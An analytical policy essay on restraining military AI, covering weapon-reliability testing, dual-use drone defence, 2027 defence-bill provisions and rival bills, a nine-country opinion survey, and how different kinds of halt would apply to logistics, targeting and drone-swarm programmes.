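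A halt that lasts until a system passes a test depends on the quality of the test. Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons is an example, because it depends on Claude's reliability. Suppose a weapon must pick the wrong target less than once in 100 attacks. To be 95% confident that it does, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake. For a limit of one mistake in 1,000, they need about 3,000. They may have to start again when engineers change the software or the enemy invents a new decoy. A government in a hurry can also lower the standard or dismiss the testers.

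### Research that both sides can use

People who want military AI research to continue and people who want to restrain it can both support better testing, since a general needs to know whether a weapon works before relying on it and a campaigner needs evidence to keep a bad one out of service. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. It would give wrong answers with full confidence. A test that revealed this would help the army avoid wasting missiles and might also save people in buildings wrongly identified as targets.

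Verification methods can also serve both export controls and treaties. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bills, wants every chip exported from the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. She wants to keep chips from China, but inspectors checking a treaty on very large models would need the same information. A tag would show where a chip was, but not what anyone was training on it.

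Defence against drones protects soldiers and civilians from weapons that already exist. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Senate's 2027 spending bill includes $2 billion for a task force that counters drones and an additional $3 billion for a group that develops and buys drones. The two can share much of their knowledge, since both need software that finds and follows a small moving object.

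Because of that overlap, the main objection is that defensive work teaches people how to attack. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who design drugs with AI, reported that they had reversed a program that normally steered them away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, though they made none of them. An interceptor that steers itself into an attacking drone might need little more than new training images to steer itself into a car. Research on reliability has a similar drawback, because fixing a weapon's faults removes the best reason not to field it.

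Research on defending against drones is never purely defensive, but some of it is much easier to turn into a weapon than the rest. A program that listens for drone engines cannot be used to attack a crowd, whereas an interceptor is already a flying weapon. A state could choose a detector over an interceptor where detection is enough, and treat an interceptor adapted to hit ground targets as a new weapon that needs a new review. It could also publish its testing methods while keeping the weaknesses it finds secret. Abandoning defensive research would leave people exposed to Russia's drones without reducing the number of drones.

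### What the 2027 defence bill would forbid

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. It would also ban AI from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard already in Directive 3000.09.

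The ban on nuclear launch would halt only one narrow function. Arms Control Today notes that it would still allow AI to help choose the targets of nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. For other weapons, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology but sets conditions. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Each system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would provide the traceability that the Geneva experts dropped from their text in September. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

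The draft does not specify how much judgment is enough for a given attack. It requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", which sets no numerical standard, and assigns the checking to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds. The duty to allow supervision is also unclear for a drone that has lost its radio link. If the duty applies only while the link works, jamming would remove the safeguard. If it always applies, the Pentagon would have to give up much of what it wants autonomy for.

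*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), points out that the Senate draft also does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its review in cases of urgent military need. That power might survive, or it might conflict with the new law. The House committee's version is much less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force.

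Rival bills differ on which systems to cover:

- The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill by Mark Kelly, covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, almost exactly as the directive does.
- Another bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because of the "or", it could include a drone that recognises a tank by itself and then waits for permission to fire.
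- The *HALO Act* (2026), a Senate bill by Adam Schiff, applies from design and testing onwards and includes weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets. Whether that covers a separate program such as Maven depends on whether lawyers count it as part of a weapon system.
- The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), which Don Beyer introduced in the House, calls for "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". That replaces one noun in the directive's phrase and leaves the vague adjective.

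None of these rules is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. Staff from the two committees have since negotiated a compromise, and Eastland's sources expected it to be released within days. It is not clear from public reports whether the military-AI provisions have survived. Support for including the planned Autonomous Warfare Command looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

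If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write the next one. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate's AI provisions are largely based on, is in line to chair the committee, so he may be willing to wait. But a new bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Eastland also notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

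The stopgap law that funds the Pentagon until 11 December generally forbids it to start new programmes, a crude halt that Congress probably imposed without thinking about AI. It delays a new test range as well as a new drone swarm, which is a good argument for halts that distinguish between them.

### Two proposals and the problem of ageing laws

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges Congress to use the 2027 bill to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. ARI also wants Congress to act and proposes two specific rules. Both organisations assume that development will continue, so they propose conditions on research and use rather than a general halt.

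One rule ARI proposes would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. ARI argues that an operator without a few seconds to decide can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice, and that a minimum would make full autonomy the exception.

Five seconds is very little time, and participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment followed bad advice even with longer. The rule also has to specify what happens if jamming cuts the link during those five seconds. Treating silence as refusal would make the drone useless under jamming, which ARI itself considers the strongest military case for autonomy, while treating it as consent would let the drone attack without the operator being able to stop it. Commanders would probably use the waiver under jamming, so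 the rule would mostly help with weapons whose operators are in contact anyway.

The other rule, which is more promising, would require an AI system to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awarded a contract. A standard document would list the system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses, so buyers could learn about a weakness while they could still refuse the product. But small companies might struggle to pay for the tests before they had a contract, and the document would go out of date with each new version of the software.

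Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated within six months, and that any policy should take account of what adversaries were doing. The defence act for 2026 gives some support to his first point. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but only by January 2028, when developers will have replaced many of today's models. Basumallik and colleagues add that the requirement excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, which may include some of the most powerful.

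Laws about what people must decide can last much longer than laws about how a machine works. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon dates from 2012, before the transformer existed, and Kelly's bill still uses it. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons would make as much sense for a 2036 model as for a 2026 one, but a required error rate or a list of approved tests could become obsolete quickly.

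Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. This would force legislators to review the rules, but a deadlocked Congress could let them lapse by accident, and this year the Senate could not even agree to begin debating the bill. It would be safer to make the prohibitions permanent and apply the sunset clause only to the technical standards. Waiting for the technology to settle is also risky because, as ARI rightly says, weapons programmes gain defenders and armies come to depend on what they have fielded.

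The limits that companies set fill only part of the gap. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but in late November Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question which uses OpenAI meant.

### What people in nine countries support

Voters draw some of the same distinctions as the bills. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged six uses of military AI, three lethal and three not. In each group the AI either advised a human, acted with a human in the loop or acted autonomously.

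Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Otherwise, people distinguished surprisingly little between the uses. The best predictor of their support was whether they thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how willing they were to see force used in international disputes. A belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was related mainly to views on fully autonomous killing.

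Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed it against a dangerous rival. The argument that stopping research would cede ground to rivals may therefore appeal even to people who fear AI.

These are associations, so they cannot show that changing someone's opinion of AI would change their view of weapons. A ranking shows which use people like least, but not whether a majority would ban it. Ipsos also asked its questions before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and those events may have made people warier of AI that only advises. Given these limits, Jungherr and colleagues have found little sign that the public wants a general halt, but some basis for a halt limited to machines that kill without human approval.

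### A logistics planner, a target list and a drone swarm

The three kinds of halt have very different effects on a program that plans fuel and ammunition deliveries, a program that proposes targets to an officer, and a swarm of small drones that finds and attacks people by itself.

| Programme | Halt by function | Halt by stage | Halt by condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistics planner** | No reason to stop | Ordinary tests before fielding | Rivals' conduct hardly matters |
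| **Target-proposing system** | Stop proposing people, keep flagging schools and hospitals | Use in exercises but not in war | Use in war once reviewers catch enough planted errors |
| **Anti-personnel swarm** | Stop everything except work on defences | Build and test, but do not field | Do not field unless a rival does |

Almost everyone would let the logistics planner continue. Its mistakes could leave a unit without ammunition, but people can check a plan before the lorries leave. Supporters of restraint might worry that faster mobilisation makes a crisis harder to stop, as railway timetables did in 1914. But halting the research would also slow the evacuation of the wounded, and a rival could not easily tell that the research had stopped.

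The target-proposing system is a harder case because armed forces already use such programs, so a halt by stage would mean withdrawing them. Supporters of continuing would refuse to do that during a war because Maven saves so much staff time. A condition on use has a better chance of being accepted. The Pentagon could let a unit use the system only if its reviewers caught, say, 90% of planted errors while working at wartime speed.

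Supporters of continuing could accept this test if the Pentagon fixed the figure in advance and tested units promptly, since no commander gains anything by bombing a school. Supporters of restraint could accept it if independent auditors saw the results and any unit that failed lost the system. They would probably still disagree about lists of people to target, because analysts can compare a building with a recent photograph or a public map but can't identify a militant that way.

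A halt by function makes the most sense for the swarm. The weapon would suit a government that cannot trust its own soldiers, and its software would decide who counted as a target. A state that halted the research would give up a way to stop an infantry attack when jamming had cut its radio links. It would still have artillery and drones that pilots steer through fibre-optic cable, but an army short of shells and pilots could lose ground.

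Supporters of continuing would object that a rival may build the swarm anyway, and that engineers who have never built one may not know how to stop it. A small test force whose drones hunt radio beacons instead of people could meet part of that objection. Engineers could study how a swarm coordinates and how to defeat it without training software to recognise human targets. Some supporters of restraint would still oppose this, because switching the drones' targets from beacons to people might not take long.

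Both sides could still agree not to field the swarm now. Supporters of restraint would agree because they think the weapon is wrong, and supporters of continuing would agree because no rival has fielded one. If a rival did, supporters of continuing would no longer feel bound by the agreement, and supporters of restraint would have to decide whether they still objected while their own soldiers were under attack.
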